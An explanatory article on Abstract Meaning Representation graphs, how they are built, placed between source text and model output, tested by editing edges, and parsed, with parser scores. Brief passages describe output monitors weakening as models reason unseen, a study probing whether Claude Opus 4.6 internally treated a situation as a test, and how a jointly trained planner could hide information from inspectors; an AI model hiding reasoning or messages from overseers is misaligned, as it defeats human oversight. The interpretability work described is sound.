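# Abstract Meaning Representation as an intermediate layer for inspecting and controlling language model output

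## How AMR writes a sentence as a graph

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation for writing the meaning of an English sentence as a small graph of labelled nodes joined by labelled arrows. The nodes are concepts, which can be events, things or properties. The arrows are roles that show how the concepts relate, especially who did what to whom. Linguists and computer scientists gave AMR its present form in the early 2010s, and annotators have since written tens of thousands of these graphs by hand.

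People can write AMR graphs by hand, but a program called a parser can also produce them from text, and a generator can turn them into text. An engineer can therefore place a graph between a source document and the text that a language model produces from it. This makes the content easier to check and edit. Readers can easily overlook a missing "not" or a swapped name in a fluent paragraph, but in a graph the "not" is a separate edge that a program can search for and an editor can delete.

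### Building one graph

Take the sentence "The nurse did not give the patient the drug." It concerns an event of giving, but English uses "give" for a good deal besides handing things over. The University of Colorado's *give-v; 12 Senses* sorts the verb's uses into twelve groups, and among the examples are French doors that give onto a terrace and a man who gives a shudder. An annotator therefore starts by choosing a sense. AMR takes its senses from PropBank, a dictionary of numbered verb senses in which each sense has its own numbered roles. The right one here is give-01, with the gloss "transfer". Its entry in the University of Colorado's *Predicate* pages has three roles:

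| Role | PropBank's description | In the nurse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ARG0 | giver | nurse |
| ARG1 | thing given | drug |
| ARG2 | entity given to | patient |

"The patient" takes ARG2 because the patient is the recipient, even though the phrase comes straight after the verb, where English usually puts the thing acted on. An annotator who assigned roles by word order would wrongly record that the nurse did not give the patient to the drug.

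ARG0 is usually the doer and ARG1 usually the thing affected, but from ARG2 upwards the meaning changes from verb to verb. The documentation of the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, the standard corpus of English sentences with hand-written graphs, includes the phrase "bond investor", in which the bond is the ARG2 of invest-01. So ARG2 is a recipient for one verb and an investment for another. A program that checks who received what has to look up each verb in the dictionary instead of collecting every ARG2 in a graph.

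AMR expresses the remaining word, "not", with an edge labelled `:polarity` that runs from the event to a minus sign. This edge completes the graph, which can be written as a list of triples. *Quick Tutorial of Smatch Calculator*, from ISI, the University of Southern California institute where AMR was developed, gives the pattern as `relation(variable, value)`. A variable is a short name for a node, here g, n, d or p.

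```
instance(g, give-01)
instance(n, nurse)
instance(d, drug)
instance(p, patient)
ARG0(g, n)
ARG1(g, d)
ARG2(g, p)
polarity(g, -)
```

The first four triples introduce the nodes and the next three connect them. The last indicates that the giving did not happen. Small changes to this list have large effects on the meaning. Swapping n and p in the ARG0 and ARG2 triples makes the patient the one who did not give the drug. Deleting only the last triple makes the graph mean that the nurse did give it.

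Behind the list stands a standard idea from the philosophy of language. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2012), in *Abstract meaning representation (amr) 1.0 specification*, describe AMR as a simplified neo-Davidsonian semantics, after the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this approach an event is a thing that exists, like a nurse or a drug, and each participant attaches to it through a statement of its own. Without the "not", the example would come out in logic as:

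∃g ∃n ∃d ∃p [ give-01(g) ∧ nurse(n) ∧ drug(d) ∧ patient(p) ∧ ARG0(g, n) ∧ ARG1(g, d) ∧ ARG2(g, p) ]

The alternative would be a single predicate with three fixed slots, give(nurse, drug, patient). The longer version is easier to edit, because a sentence that mentions no recipient lacks the ARG2 statement, and a time or place can be added as another statement. Negation fits the scheme less well. A logician would have to decide which part of the formula to put "it is not the case that" in front of, whereas AMR attaches a minus sign to the event and doesn't specify which part is negated.

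Annotators do not usually write triples. They write PENMAN notation, which packs the same graph into nested brackets:

```
(g / give-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (n / nurse)
   :ARG1 (d / drug)
   :ARG2 (p / patient))
```

The documentation of Penman, a software library for handling such graphs, explains the notation. The variable stands before the slash and the concept after it, so the slash means the same as `instance` in the triples. A colon introduces a role, which is followed by another bracketed node, a constant such as the minus sign, or the bare variable of a node that has its brackets elsewhere in the graph. The outermost node, here the giving, is the root of the graph. The indentation is only for human readers, and engineers often put the whole graph on one line. The written-out form is called linearized AMR, and language models read and write it when they work with these graphs.

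The nurse example follows the official rules for roles and negation. *About the AMR Checker* (Hermjakob, 2013) lists the mistakes that checking software flags for annotators, including a role that the verb's entry does not contain. Give-01 has ARG0, ARG1 and ARG2, so the example's three roles pass. The minus sign is also in the right place, because "not" negates the giving. In *Coreference (AMR annotation guidance)*, a sentence about John, who "tried not to look at himself", likewise has the polarity edge on the looking rather than the trying, because "not" negates the looking.

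The concept `nurse` is more debatable. Hermjakob's first example of a mistake is "teacher", which an annotator should write as a person who teaches, using the frame for "teach". For "nurse", the plain concept still looks like the better reading of the rule. Although English has a verb "to nurse", the noun is not built from it the way "teacher" is built from "teach", and a nurse on holiday is still a nurse. The graph correctly has no nodes for "the" and "did", because AMR leaves out articles and tense.

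### One node with two parents

In the nurse graph, every node except the root has exactly one incoming arrow, which makes the graph a tree. Many sentences do not fit into a tree. In "The nurse wants to leave", the nurse is both the one who wants and the one who would leave, although the word "nurse" occurs once and "leave" has no subject of its own.

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (n / nurse)
   :ARG1 (l / leave-11
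            :ARG0 n))
```

Leave-11 is the departing sense of "leave". The last line has a bare `n`, which refers back to the existing nurse node, rather than a new bracketed node. A node with two or more incoming arrows is re-entrant. PENMAN notation needs variables to show re-entrancy, since nested brackets alone can only describe trees, according to the Penman documentation. In "The nurse wants the patient to leave," the last line would be `:ARG0 (p / patient)` because the patient is the one leaving.

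The same device handles pronouns. For "The boy lost his toy", annotators following the guidance link the toy to the boy's variable and create no node for "his". They treat quoted speech the same way. When the boy says "I am hungry", the boy's node fills the role of the hungry person, and "I" gets no node. A single node can have many roles this way. In the Linguistic Data Consortium's example, "Pascale was charged with public intoxication and resisting arrest", the name appears once but Pascale's variable appears four times, as the person charged, the person drunk, the person resisting, and the person under arrest.

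This helps somebody inspecting text, because every reference is explicit and they don't have to work out who "she" was. But a human annotator or a parser has to choose a referent for each pronoun, and a wrong choice looks the same in the graph as a right one.

Names get a small structure of their own. The node carries the kind of thing, and the name hangs from it:

```
(o / organization
   :wiki "World_Health_Organization"
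   :name (n / name
            :op1 "World"
            :op2 "Health"
            :op3 "Organization"))
```

The `:wiki` edge holds the title of the English Wikipedia page. A text that has "WHO" instead would produce a different `:name` part but the same `:wiki` value, so a program could still match the two. The Linguistic Data Consortium gives the example of "US" and "United States of America". Where Wikipedia has no page, as for most nurses, annotators write `:wiki -`, where the minus sign does not mark negation.

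### Many wordings, one graph

The corpus documentation gives the same graph for "The girl adjusted the machine", "The machine was adjusted by the girl" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine". The graph has adjust-01 at the root, the girl as ARG0 and the machine as ARG1. The machine is the object of the verb in the first sentence and the subject in the second, while the third expresses the event as a noun. The graph stays the same because PropBank defines roles by the part each participant plays in the event, and the machine is the thing adjusted in all three. The nurse graph likewise represents "The drug was not given to the patient by the nurse", and PropBank lists the noun "giving" under the same sense as the verb.

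AMR also uses verb frames to represent words other than verbs and their matching nouns. "Bond investor" contains no verb, but its graph represents a person who is the ARG0 of invest-01. "Undetectable" becomes possible-01, marked with a minus sign, and detect-01. To fit such pieces under a single root, annotators can reverse the direction of a role without changing the relation by adding `-of` to its label. The investor then appears as `(p / person :ARG0-of (i / invest-01 ...))`.

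The choice of root carries some information. *A Survey of AMR Applications* (Wein and Opitz, 2024) calls the root the linguistic focus of the sentence. In its example, a cat drinks water, and moving the root from "drink" to "water" makes the graph fit "it is water that the cat drinks".

Wein and Opitz expect two sentences to have the same graph when they match in both meaning and content words. Sentences that match only in meaning can have different graphs. In *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, Mansouri (2025) gives the example of "He was absent" and "He was not present", which mean the same thing, but one graph contains absent-01 and the other contains present-02 with a minus sign. Similarly, a hospital note that the nurse did not *administer* the drug would have a different event concept from the one in the graph above. AMR removes differences of grammar but keeps most differences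 of vocabulary, so anyone who compares two graphs has to deal with the vocabulary separately.

AMR also doesn't give annotators a sequence of rules for getting from the words to the graph, and its nodes aren't linked to particular words. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, this makes annotation fast. However, it also makes it harder to trace an odd node back to the phrase it came from. The corpus includes word-to-node links, but a program produced them and no annotator has checked them.

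An AMR graph is easy to confuse with two more familiar structures, the syntax tree and the knowledge graph. A syntax tree shows grammatical form by grouping the words of a sentence into phrases. Unlike AMR, it keeps words like "the" and "did", and it looks different for the active and the passive. Banarescu and colleagues note that AMR, like a syntax tree, provides a single connected structure for the whole sentence. A knowledge graph stores facts about the world, and a node in it stands for the same individual wherever that individual comes up. In AMR, the variable n means only "the nurse in this sentence". An event can also appear in an AMR graph without having taken place. The graph for "The nurse wants to leave" has a node for the leaving, and a program that copied it into a hospital database as a fact would record a departure that may never have happened. Researchers do convert AMR graphs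 into knowledge graphs, but they have to add information that a single sentence does not supply.

### From the Penman project to the present corpus

PENMAN notation is older than AMR. In the 1980s, the Penman project built software that generated English sentences from plans submitted by other programs. Each plan specified a sentence's meaning in what became known as the Sentence Plan Language, and the software chose the words. The bracketed graph was therefore first used to generate text, and only much later to represent existing text.

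The name "Abstract Meaning Representation" first referred to a descendant of that language. Langkilde and Knight (1998) introduced it in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* as the input to a generator called Nitrogen. They complained that existing general-purpose generators required "a daunting amount of linguistic detail", including parts of speech, number, gender, definiteness and tense. Few applications had this information in their databases, so many used fill-in templates instead. A template for a restaurant's cuisine might produce an awkward sentence such as "Top of the Mark's food type is American."

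Nitrogen accepted much vaguer input. Langkilde and Knight show a graph with an event of eating, some dogs as its agent and a bone as its patient. Grammar rules expanded such a graph into a lattice, a compact network of all the wordings the rules allowed. A statistical component then picked the most fluent path, using counts of which words follow which in real English. The possible results for this graph ranged from "The dogs ate the bone" to "Dogs will eat a bone." A client could specify the tense or leave it out. Leaving it out was convenient for whoever had to write the graph, but "ate" and "will eat" are not interchangeable when the graph is supposed to preserve what a document said.

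Nitrogen's graphs used named roles such as `:agent` and `:patient` and took their concepts from the SENSUS knowledge base. Present-day AMR instead uses PropBank's senses and numbered roles. Banarescu and colleagues wrote the specification in 2012 and followed it in 2013 with the paper that most later work cites. Their aim had shifted from generating text to "sembanking", building a large collection of sentences annotated with their meanings. According to Mansouri, annotators first labeled about 5,600 sentences by hand, including the text of *The Little Prince*. Public releases followed with roughly 13,000 sentences in 2014, 39,000 in 2017 and 59,000 in 2020.

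That last release, AMR 3.0, contains 59,255 English sentences. Developers train on 55,635 of them and keep the rest for tuning and testing. Researchers call a graph gold if a trained annotator wrote it, and gold graphs very often come from this corpus. According to the documentation, about seven in ten of the sentences are from online discussion forums. A separate set of 6,952 biomedical graphs is not part of the release, so a sentence about a nurse and a drug is quite unlike the typical training example. The great majority of the graphs had only one annotator each, and the Linguistic Data Consortium acknowledges that errors and inconsistencies remain. It also warns that AMR is heavily biased towards English and is not a language-neutral representation of meaning for translation.

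Planning a text as a graph and then generating the text from it is therefore the oldest use of this notation. For decades this was hard to do well because the tools for making graphs and for turning them into text were weak. A person or a program had to supply the graph, and Langkilde and Knight observed that in translation the deeper meaning of a source sentence is often difficult to obtain. A generator with wide coverage also needed enormous lexicons and grammars; Nitrogen's lexicon alone had 110,000 entries.

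In their survey of papers that put AMR to practical use, Wein and Opitz counted no more than four a year from 2014 to 2019, then 10 in 2020, 26 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. They attribute much of this growth to better parsers and generators, which developers now make by fine-tuning pretrained neural networks on linearized graphs. They also caution that neither parsing nor generation is a solved problem.

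## Choosing where the graph sits and what it then reveals

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' charts, and one summary contains the sentence "The nurse did not give the patient the drug." An engineer could put an AMR graph in any of three places in this system. The graph could be identical in all three, but what an inspector can learn from it depends on where it sits.

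```
Side input:     source text --> parser --> graph --+
                source text -----------------------+--> language model --> output

Check:          source text --> language model --> output --> parser --> graph

Content plan:   source text --> planner --> graph --> generator --> output
```

The planner in the last diagram produces the graph. It can be a person, a program that picks nodes from the graphs of source sentences, or another language model.

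When the graph is a side input, the model receives it together with the text it was parsed from. Some of the systems that Wein and Opitz survey put the graph into the prompt, while others encode it as numbers and join those to the model's encoding of the text. An inspector can use the graph to see how the parser analysed the source text, and can catch a mistake such as "not" attached to the wrong event before the model writes anything. The graph is weak evidence about the output, though, because the model also had the source text and might have produced the same summary without the graph. Results so far are mixed on whether the extra input makes models more accurate.

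When the graph serves as a check, a parser builds it from the finished summary. If the parser makes no mistakes, the inspector may conclude that the summary contains this claim about the nurse, the patient and the drug. A program can then compare the graph with one made from the chart, which is how graph-based detectors look for unsupported content. Because the check needs only the finished text, it works on a model whose internals outsiders cannot see, and just as well on a summary that a doctor typed.

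A graph used as a content plan exists before the text does. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Multi-Document Summarization* (2018) describes a pipeline of this kind for news. One component selects sets of similar sentences from a group of articles, another derives a summary graph from each set, and a third turns each graph into a sentence. Developers can train each component separately on a small amount of data. The main benefit for an inspector is being able to read and correct the plan before the generator produces any text. If the finished summary contains an error, the inspector can also check whether it was already in the plan. If it was, it came from selection or planning; otherwise, it came from the generator.

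One graph can occupy two of these positions in turn. Wein and Opitz mention a method for removing "translationese", the stiff phrasing that translation often leaves behind. The method parses a finished translation into a graph, which at this stage describes existing text. It then generates a new version from that graph, which now helps determine the output.

### Describing a sentence and causing one

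Two models could both output the nurse sentence for different reasons. One might have a chart entry recording the missed dose, while the other has no such entry and produces the sentence because similar charts in its training data often contained one. The parser receives the same nine words in both cases, so it returns the same graph, as it would for a nurse's honest report or for a lie.

When a parser P is applied to finished output y, the graph P(y) depends only on y. Two processes that produce the same sentence therefore get the same graph, however different they are inside. The graph describes the sentence and not the computation that produced it, although a diagram of concepts joined by arrows is easy to mistake for a diagram of reasoning. It makes the sentence's content easier to search and compare, but adds no evidence about how the sentence was produced.

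With a content plan, the text is generated from the graph, rather than the graph from the text. The output is g(G), where G is the plan and g is the generator. A minus sign in the plan can therefore cause a "not" in the text.

The plan explains the text only as far as the generator follows it, and how well anyone can explain the plan itself depends on who or what produced it. A person who wrote it can explain the choices, and if a program ranked the nodes by a score, an engineer can look up the scores. If a language model wrote it, the graph records what the model selected but not why. Suppose the plan leaves out the missed dose. The entry might have been in a part of the chart that never reached the model, or training might have taught the model to drop routine entries. Both cases lead to the same plan. A content plan is still valuable because it lets people approve what a system is about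 to write, but the reasons for selecting that content can remain as opaque as before.

### Lee's proposal for an interface

Fei-Tzin Lee's Columbia University doctoral dissertation, *Structured representations as a lens for meaning* (2025), proposes using AMR for both checking and planning, as "an interface to model behavior". On a personal website, Lee writes that the thesis work aims to make neural language models interpretable and controllable.

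Lee argues that people can exchange information reliably because they share some knowledge of the world and an understanding of how language packs information into sentences. According to Lee, large language models appear to learn a working approximation of both, but their persistent unsupported statements indicate that neither is consistent with the human version. To ensure that machines express meaning through language the way humans do, Lee proposes adding a representation that people can read and change.

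A person or program analysing text can use the graph as a "content sketch" to find the content that related texts share. In text generation, the graph becomes a content plan, and the user can change the plan or specify details of wording before the model writes the sentence. Lee's research covers both uses, starting with how to build the graphs. An AMR graph covers one sentence, so Lee first studied the errors that arise when programs merge sentence graphs into a document graph, and designed a merging method that improved content selection for summaries. For analysis, Lee developed models that pair up the nodes of different graphs, along with two methods for evaluating text. For generation, Lee combined AMR plans with pretrained language models.

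Lee presents AMR as a description of semantic structures in the human mind, which is a bold claim for a notation that omits tense and is heavily biased towards English. The practical proposal doesn't depend on that claim. A plan is useful if people can read it and the generator follows it, whether or not anything in the brain resembles it. "Behavior" is the right word for what this interface gives access to, because both uses concern the content of texts and neither involves looking inside the network.

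### Changing one edge

Researchers can establish whether a graph is an intermediate layer by changing one edge, generating the text again, and checking that the text's meaning changes only in the relation that edge represents.

In the nurse graph, an experimenter might delete the `:polarity` edge. The new text should be "The nurse gave the patient the drug", or a paraphrase of it. If the "not" is still there, the generator got it from somewhere other than the plan. If the new text reads "The nurse gave the patient the drug at noon", the generator responded to the edit but also added a time. To pass the test, the generator must remove the "not" and leave the rest of the content unchanged. Checking only for the "not" would usually pass a generator that writes something unrelated each time, and checking only for unwanted changes would pass one that ignores its plan.

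"No other respect" refers to meaning, not wording, since removing a negation also changes the verb form, from "did not give" to "gave". Many generators also vary their wording between runs, so the experimenter should first generate several texts from the unedited graph to see how much they differ without any edit.

A graph used as a check fails the test because the output already exists and editing the graph cannot change it. When the graph is a side input, the result is uncertain because the model receives both the chart and an edited graph that contradicts it, and the new summary may agree with either.

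Researchers who study the insides of neural networks rely on the same principle. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld argue that this result was convincing because the test was separate from the explanation and could have refuted it. A content plan needs the same kind of test, since reading the plan cannot show that the generator follows it. Someone has to change the plan and check whether the new text reflects the change.

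*Using Structured Content Plans for Fine-grained Syntactic Control* (Lee, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes close to this test. Earlier control methods mostly set properties of a whole text, such as its topic or sentiment. They could not target a single verb in a summary because the verb did not exist until the model wrote it. A content plan already has a node for the verb, and that node can be tagged.

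The team fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, to write sentences from linearized AMR graphs. They trained it on 500,000 sentences from news articles, with graphs produced by an automatic parser. Some versions of the model also received tags for features that plain AMR doesn't record: active or passive voice, tense, and whether a person appears by name or as "she", "he" or "they". For example, a node could read `receive :active`. In the test graphs, the team then swapped active with passive and past with present, and randomised the tags for names and pronouns. A program labelled the generated sentences and compared the labels with the tags.

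The scores below are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels and missing ones. The untagged model never receives the tags, so it produces the same sentences in both conditions.

| Feature | Untagged model, original tags | Tagged model, original tags | Untagged model, flipped tags | Tagged model, flipped tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 0.833 | 0.965 | 0.048 | 0.498 |
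| Tense | 0.691 | 0.979 | 0.185 | 0.784 |
| Pronoun | 0.720 | 0.996 | 0.204 | 0.980 |
| Name or no name | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.399 |

The flipped columns matter most here because a model can score well on the original tags by writing the most common form. About 93% of the labelled verbs were active, which probably explains how the untagged model reached 0.833 for voice with no information about it. When the flipped tags specify an unusual form, only a model that uses them can score well. On these tags, control over pronouns was nearly perfect and control over tense was good. Voice is harder to judge because verbs such as "sleep" have no passive, so no generator could have scored full marks. The tag for names made almost no difference, so an inspector who saw it in a plan would have had no reason to expect the text to match.

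The experiment mostly addresses the first condition, that the text should change when the plan does. Lee and colleagues flipped all the tags of one kind at once, and the tags govern grammar rather than content. There is little evidence for the second condition, that nothing else should change. They compared the generated sentences with the originals using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, but reported scores only for unflipped tags.

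One of their examples shows why the second condition must be measured separately. The graph had a shrine as the ARG0 of see-01 and visitors as the ARG1, and the untagged model wrote "For centuries, the shrine has seen visitors from all religions." With the verb tagged as passive, the tagged model wrote "The shrine has been seen by visitors from all religions for centuries." The verb is passive, as the tag required, but the visitors are now doing the seeing, and a check of voice alone would have counted this as a success.

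### How content gets around the plan

The shrine sentence probably came out this way because people look at shrines far more often than the reverse. A pretrained generator has learned a great many such regularities, which make its sentences fluent but can also add content that isn't in the plan.

Tense is the simplest case, because an English sentence usually needs one and plain AMR doesn't supply it. Given a graph about changes in the intensity of a forecast that didn't indicate time, the untagged model added the future tense and wrote "There will also be changes in forecast intensity." Lee and colleagues included tense tags partly to prevent invented claims about when an event took place.

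Generators also add details that are missing from the graph, even when the sentence doesn't need them. One graph contained a person named just "Jim". The untagged model called him Jim O'Brien, and a model with tags for people called him Jim Hightower. Lee and colleagues found that all their models occasionally invented details, especially numbers and the names of people and countries.

Training encourages this because a generator learns to reproduce sentences from their graphs. When a sentence contains something its graph lacks, because AMR leaves it out or the parser missed it, training rewards the generator for supplying it. A training set of 500,000 automatically parsed sentences contains many such mismatches.

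Another result suggests that a generator can reconstruct much of a sentence without edge labels. Lee and colleagues trained a version of the tagged model on graphs with no edge labels, so nothing marked the ARG0 or the ARG1. The BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.731 to 0.713. A version trained without brackets as well, on little more than a list of concepts and tags, still scored 0.666. This doesn't prove that the full model doesn't use edge labels. The stripped-down models were trained separately, and the order of the concepts still carried information, since the ARG0 came before the ARG1 in the examples the paper prints. BLEU is also poor at detecting swapped roles, because exchanging the nurse and the patient leaves a sentence with the same words.

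Still, the small drop is what one would expect with ordinary sentences. Given the concepts nurse, give, drug and patient, almost anyone would guess that the nurse gives the drug to the patient. The labels are essential when a patient hands a drug back to a nurse. An experimenter should therefore run the one-edge test on edits that make the content unlikely, because a generator that follows the plan only when it is plausible may be relying on plausibility rather than the labels.

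Generating text from the same plan several times helps to find details the generator added. If a surname differs between runs, the plan did not determine it. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a generator can add the same unsupported detail every time.

An engineer can also let content bypass the plan by accident. If the generator receives the source text as well as the plan, perhaps to help with names and tense, the plan becomes a side input again. The content of a correct sentence might then come from the source, and deleting something from the plan no longer guarantees that it stays out of the text.

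### Reading internal activity instead

Another group of tools translates a language model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more of the processing is not written out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Parsing a model's output into AMR does not help with this, because the graph can represent only what is in the output.

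Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one such tool. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode the state of the computation. The tool uses two further models. A verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a short description of it in English. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The developers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

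FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many examples. A system that always returned the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This addresses what a model was representing while it produced a text, a question AMR leaves open. The developers used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was internally treating a situation as a test without saying so in its output. In the hospital example, a content plan can show only that the missed dose was left out, but a reader of activations might look for signs that the planning model had represented the dose before omitting it.

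Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an intervention much like the one-edge test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions into activations and shifted the model's state along the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of its completions were odd. Editing a content plan is more direct, because the plan is the generator's input. The description is only a translation of the model's state, so the researchers have to translate the edit back into activations for it to have any effect.

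Errors are also harder to recognise in a description of an activation than in a sentence's graph. A trained annotator can compare an AMR graph with the sentence and point to a wrong role. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description's accuracy, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The method relies instead on reconstructing the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

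Some false statements are easy to find because they are about the text the model was given. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details.

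The reconstruction objective in this work does not require the descriptions to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's content. The developers kept them readable by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting away from that style. A planner and a generator could drift in the same way if an engineer trained them together and rewarded them only for good final texts. An unusual sense number or a particular order of edges might then carry information that no PropBank entry defines, and an inspector who read the graph by the official rules would miss it. One safeguard is to keep testing the generator on plans that people wrote, since those cannot contain such hidden information.

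## Parsing text into graphs and finding the parser's errors

Checks, side inputs and many content plans depend on a parser. If the parser omits the minus sign in the nurse graph, every later step works from a graph in which the patient got the drug. Parsers now score about as well as human annotators on the standard measure, but they still produce graphs that reverse or scramble the meaning of a sentence, and some of these errors barely lower the score.

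### How parsers build a graph

Most current parsers treat parsing as translation. The sentence goes in and linearized AMR comes out, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the sentence x and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole graph string y is the product of these steps:

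P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Researchers call this a sequence-to-sequence parser. A widely used example is SPRING (2021), a version of BART fine-tuned on gold graphs. AMRBart (2022) adds a round of pretraining on graphs. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) reports that AMRBart's training also included 200,000 news sentences parsed by SPRING. Graphs made this way take almost no effort to produce, but a parser trained on them can learn the first parser's mistakes.

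This method doesn't guarantee that the output string is a valid graph, since a single missing bracket makes it invalid. Re-entrancy is even harder to get right. For "The nurse wants to leave", the network has to write the nurse's variable a second time, several tokens after introducing it, but a new node there would look just as well formed. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, lists this among the general weaknesses of representing a graph as a line of text.

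A transition-based parser builds the graph through a series of actions. It keeps a buffer of words still to come, a stack of items it is working on, and the part of the graph built so far. Simplified, its work on the nurse sentence might go like this:

```
"nurse"      create node nurse
"not"        create the minus sign
"give"       create node give-01
             draw ARG0 from give-01 to nurse
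             draw polarity from give-01 to the minus sign
"patient"    create node patient
             draw ARG2 from give-01 to patient
"drug"       create node drug
             draw ARG1 from give-01 to drug
```

Because each action happens at a particular word, an inspector can trace each node back to the text, a link that AMR itself doesn't supply. But according to Ho, the parser commits to one action at a time, so one wrong action can lead to others, and relations between distant words are difficult to parse. Older graph-based parsers first identified all the concepts, then searched for the best set of edges to connect them.

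### Smatch on the nurse graph

Smatch, the standard score, compares a parser's graph with the gold graph for the same sentence. Both graphs become lists of triples, like the eight triples of the nurse graph. Variable names are arbitrary, so the software searches for the pairing of variables that makes the most triples match. If Gp is the parser's set of triples and Gg the gold set, the score, as Li and Fowlie (2025), in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, write it, is

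Smatch = 2 × |Gp ∩ Gg| / (|Gp| + |Gg|)

This is an F1 value, calculated over triples.

If the parser drops the negation, its graph has seven triples, all of which are in the eight-triple gold graph, so the score is 14/15, or 0.93. If the parser keeps the negation but swaps the nurse and the patient, both graphs have eight triples and six of them match, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. No pairing of variables gives a higher score. Pairing nurse with nurse leaves two role triples unmatched, and pairing nurse with patient matches the roles but leaves two `instance` triples unmatched. Smatch software usually counts one more triple for the root, which raises the two scores to 0.94 and 0.78.

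A graph that records a missed dose as given scores 0.93 because Smatch gives every triple the same weight. A single missing triple lowers the score less when the graph has more triples. If the nurse had a three-part name, with the usual name and Wikipedia edges, the gold graph would have 14 triples, and a graph without the negation would score 0.96.

Names distort comparisons between parsers as well. Published scores usually pool the triples of a whole test set, so sentences with many names count for more. In *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, Opitz and Frank (2022) note that "The bird sings" has three triples and "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight, although the singing is the main content of both. On their sample from AMR 3.0, a parser based on the pretrained model BART scored two points higher than one based on T5 when the triples were pooled, but the two tied when scores were averaged over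 sentences.

### What parsers score now

In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues ran six published parsers on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0 and prompted two general-purpose models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, to write the graphs directly. Li and Fowlie prompted GPT-4o with five worked examples from the training set. Ho fine-tuned small Llama models without reinforcement learning. Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues also fine-tuned small Llama models, but added reinforcement learning, in *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). The AMRBart score below comes from Yuen and colleagues.

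| Parser | How its developers or testers adapted it to AMR | Smatch on AMR 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SPRING | fine-tuned BART | 0.845 |
| AMRBart | fine-tuned BART with graph pretraining | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.819 |
| IBM transition parser | trained to choose actions | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | fine-tuning | 0.804 |
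| GPT-4o | prompt with five examples | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | prompt only | 0.12 |
| Ministral-14B | prompt only | 0.09 |

Small differences in this table mean little because the teams prepared the data differently. SPRING scored 0.845 in Kumar and colleagues' test but 0.802 in Barta and colleagues' test, which removed the Wikipedia links and used a revised version of Smatch. The Llama model with reinforcement learning beat SPRING in the only test that included both.

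Researchers often compare such scores with a human agreement of 0.83, which SPRING and AMRBart exceed, but the comparison is loose. Opitz and Frank explain that 0.83 is how closely an average annotator matched a consensus graph on newswire. The figure was 0.79 on web text, where two newly trained annotators working separately reached only 0.71. People can also disagree for good reasons, since some sentences have two readings, whereas a parser's differences from the gold graph include plain mistakes. A Smatch score of 0.84 doesn't distinguish valid alternative readings from mistakes.

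### Why general models do worse

GPT-4o's score of 0.60 looks surprisingly low for a model that writes fluent English and can explain who did what to whom. Formatting errors explain little of it. Without any examples, 85% of the older GPT-3.5's outputs were not valid graphs, but with five examples, 86% of GPT-4o's were valid, and a script that repaired brackets and similar slips raised this to 98%.

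Li and Fowlie attribute most of GPT-4o's difficulty with AMR parsing to scarce training data and to conventions that can't be guessed. Even if all of AMR 3.0 was in the training data, it is very little text for a model of this kind. AMR represents "baker" as a person who bakes, and "Go!" needs a node for "you", which isn't in the sentence. GPT-4o got 14% of nouns like "baker" and 4% of commands right, compared with 84% and 66% for AMRBart. PropBank's sense numbers are another obstacle. The number in leave-11 doesn't suggest departing, so a model has to have seen it or look it up.

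GPT-4o did better than AMRBart where general knowledge helps. It found 33% of the hard Wikipedia titles that were missing from the AMR training data, while AMRBart found 9%. It also got 61% of unseen concepts right, against 45% for AMRBart. With only one worked example in the prompt, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its overall score from 0.60 to 0.55.

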